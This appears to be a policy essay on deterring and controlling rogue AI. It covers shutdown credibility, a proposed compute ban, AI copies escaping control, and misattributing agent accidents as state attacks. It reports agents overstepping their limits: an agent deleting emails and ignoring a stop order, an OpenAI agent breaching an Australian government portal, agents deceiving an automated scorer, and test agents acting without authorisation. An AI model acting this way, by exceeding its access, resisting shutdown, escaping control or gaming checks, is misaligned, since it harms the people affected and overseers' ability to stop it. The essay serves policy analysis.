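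At present, a threat to shut down an isolated AI is more credible than a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would do humans very little harm. That could change as people come to rely on AI. Suppose an AI's misconduct does society 30 units of harm and switching it off would do 5. Humans will then switch it off. But if hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the AI, and switching it off would do 60 units of harm, humans will probably tolerate the misconduct, and the threat won't deter the AI.

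Stopping an AI can also be difficult in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an AI agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval. It deleted hundreds of messages and kept going after she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to rush to her computer to end the process. Her experience shows that even an expert can have trouble stopping a fairly simple agent. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) recounts the incident and cites a report by Kiteworks, which found that 60% of organisations don't know how to stop a malfunctioning agent quickly. Kiteworks is a data security company, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

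### Threatening a government that has lost control

Suppose Beijing warns that it will retaliate for any AI attack on China's power grid. The warning may deter an American president from ordering an attack, but it can't deter an AI that has escaped from an American laboratory unless the AI cares about the retaliation.

The threat might still work earlier by giving Washington a reason to supervise its AI companies more closely. States already hold other governments responsible for groups on their territory. In 2001 the United States threatened the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda, and invaded Afghanistan when they refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. That threat failed even though the Taliban could probably have met the demand. But a government may be unable to recall an AI that has copied itself to computers in 20 countries.

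Reassurance fails for the same reason. A president can promise that the United States won't attack first, but the promise doesn't cover AI systems it no longer controls.

### How the option of stopping could disappear

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Californian non-profit MIRI, asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should.

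He starts from a plan that might work today. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would help people get around the limit. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. Existing AI systems could keep running, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

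Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" for systems that could cause a catastrophe themselves, help build another system that would, or be modified to do either. Governments have to act before anyone trains such a system, because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

He lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan. The table groups the main ones.

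| What goes wrong | How it could happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, more countries making chips | With difficulty |
| Small sites become powerful enough | Better algorithms, training spread across many sites | Almost impossible for better algorithms, difficult for spread-out training |
| A dangerous model exists | A developer trains one, or someone steals or releases it | Almost impossible |
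| Governments can't agree to act | Economic dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement | Often, though dependence is hard to undo |

Better algorithms may be the hardest of these to prevent. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need only ten chips roughly two to eight and a half years from now, if training took equally long. Monitoring large data centres would then achieve very little.

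A dangerous model would also be very hard to eliminate. The files for the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove this to a rival. The same problem would spoil a peace deal with an AI, because the AI couldn't prove that it had given up its hidden copies as agreed.

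Some future systems may be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Barnett notes that not all such systems would be dangerous, but he cites a RAND study of extreme measures for stopping one that was. These include shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

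An international ban would itself depend on deterrence, because states would have to believe that others would detect a violation and respond, in extreme cases with force. Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to this, but also thinks that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the ban. That seems right for small violators but is less convincing for a nuclear power, because leaders' fear of AI would have to outweigh their fear of nuclear war.

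A war between the United States and China would probably end any chance of a ban. It would cut off negotiations, and each side might hope that more advanced AI would help it win. Preventing war between states is therefore part of keeping AI under control, even if the war starts for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Barnett thinks governments won't recognize the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model exactly what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early, starting with measures that keep the option of a ban open and require fairly little sacrifice.

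One priority is to find existing chips and prevent smuggling. New chips could contain tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location and stop the chips from working if someone disables the devices. Governments could also encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.

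Barnett also wants research into devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use, because without them a ban might require switching chips off altogether. AI developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, and governments might station inspectors at their sites, as the United States does at nuclear power stations. The United States and China could start by exchanging information about where their large data centres are and what their latest systems can do.

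These measures can be worthwhile even if the danger is uncertain. Suppose they cost 1 unit a year for ten years, and being able to stop AI development would be worth 100 units if it proved necessary. The measures are then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that stopping will be necessary and will be possible only because of them. Barnett doesn't estimate that chance, and someone who thinks a ban will never be necessary would put it close to zero.

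Some of the measures conflict with resilience, because a few large, well-mapped data centres are easy to monitor but also easy to bomb. Inspectors could partly reconcile the two aims by checking several protected sites instead of one exposed one, but each extra site makes inspection harder.

### The agents that got out in 2026

Several AI agents reached outside computers without permission in 2026, and one of the best documented cases happened in Australia. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told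 Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office found out nine days later.

The harm appears to have been small. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* notes that the portal held overall statistics and was separate from the systems that hold people's claims and payments. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records.

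But OpenAI agents had also reached at least four other Australian government websites, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. OpenAI has since started monitoring training in real time and reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

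Other companies besides OpenAI have been affected. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* describes similar reports from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and observes that companies often didn't notice the incidents until later. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. The testers found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

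War in Goldstein's sense is large-scale, violent and sustained, and these incidents were none of those things. The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks people had given them. Even in the Hugging Face attack, investigators found that the agents' deception targeted an automated scoring system, not people. Loris Degioanni, of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with a task, password or tool a human has provided.

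Being able to break into a website also doesn't mean being able to defeat a country. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly served tactical purposes and have seldom achieved the strategic results people hoped for, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think familiar controls can contain most of the danger from AI agents.

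The incidents are better evidence about control. If a leading company needed weeks to learn that its own agent had entered a foreign government's computers, that government's rivals can't assume that an intrusion from the company's network was deliberate, or that it was an accident.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

In early July 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face attack, AI agents entered Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Il Foglio reports that the suspected attacker had links to China. Taiwan's government confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not name a culprit. The attackers' tools included OpenClaw, the same freely available software that emptied Yue's inbox. Investigators may therefore learn little from an agent's software about who sent it, or whether anyone did.

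How a government interprets an intrusion will depend partly on what else is happening. Suppose that in calm years Chinese investigators trace 100 intrusions to the computers of American AI companies, and 95 are accidents while 5 are operations ordered by Washington. Any one intrusion then has a 5% chance of being deliberate. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might order 45 such operations while the number of accidents stayed at 95. The chance would rise to 32%, even if the intrusion looked identical.

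The risk of war also depends on the target. Nobody would start a war over health statistics, and Australia is an American ally. An agent that got into a missile-warning network while looking for missing data would be much more alarming, because an enemy preparing a first strike would want access to the same network.

RAND's exercises suggest that the response to an AI-enabled attack could depend heavily on whether a state or a rogue AI was responsible. In the first part, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. Predd and colleagues found that participants would treat it as an act of war if China had done it, and would want to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. Participants thought it would be very difficult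 to do both. They also favoured more aggressive responses when unsure whether further attacks would follow.

The participants learned after one simulated week that AI agents were responsible, but Australia did not learn about the Medicare breach for 83 days. A government that has to respond to a serious attack within days may choose between mobilising against China and asking China for help before it knows which makes sense.

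An official denial might not convince everyone. In November 2026 American officials said no foreign government was behind a series of outages, AND Magazine reports, but Senator Jack Reed still called for an independent investigation of one that had halted flights. Foreign officials would have even less reason to accept the American government's account of an incident in their own country.

Some measures are useful whoever is responsible. RAND's participants called these "no-regret" options. Examples include strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, July 2026) builds a national strategy on the same idea. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", adapting a phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems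 whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and that they spread when everything happens too fast for people to step in. Jackson thinks AI agents will make many systems more like this.

He recommends limits on how fast agents can act and what they can reach, manual backups for power and communications, and ways to stop one AI in a data centre without switching off everything else there. A country that could keep its power on during an attack would have more time to find out who was behind it, and would be less likely to retaliate against the wrong government.

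### Would shared danger bring rivals together?

Accidents can cross borders as easily as attacks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Jackson estimates the losses at roughly $13 billion. A rogue AI that kept spreading could do far more damage, and neither the United States nor China could remove it from the other's networks.

Suppose each country would lose 50 if such an AI spread unchecked. Together they have a 90% chance of containing it, but either one alone has only a 30% chance. Each country loses 10 by cooperating, because it has to reveal something about its networks and its own AI. A country that cooperates expects to lose 15 in total, and one that acts alone expects to lose 35, so even bitter rivals would do better to cooperate.

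Resilience could weaken this incentive. If one country had prepared so well that it could lose only 10 to the AI, it would expect to lose 7 by acting alone and 11 by cooperating, so it might leave its rival to suffer. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because Jackson presents resilience as a source of national advantage and writes that a country protected against its competitors' accidents could pull ahead of them.

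The countries would also have to agree on what had happened. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance that distinguishes "control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its limits without instructions, from acts an adversary directed. An article in Eurasia Review argues for an international record of such incidents and near misses, with a standard account of the agent's task, the limit it broke, the evidence and the effects. The channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could carry such reports.

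Regularly reporting minor incidents would also make a government's report of a serious one more credible. If China had already received 50 accurate reports about American AI agents, including some that embarrassed Washington, it would have more reason to believe the next one than if Washington reported only when it needed to avoid retaliation.
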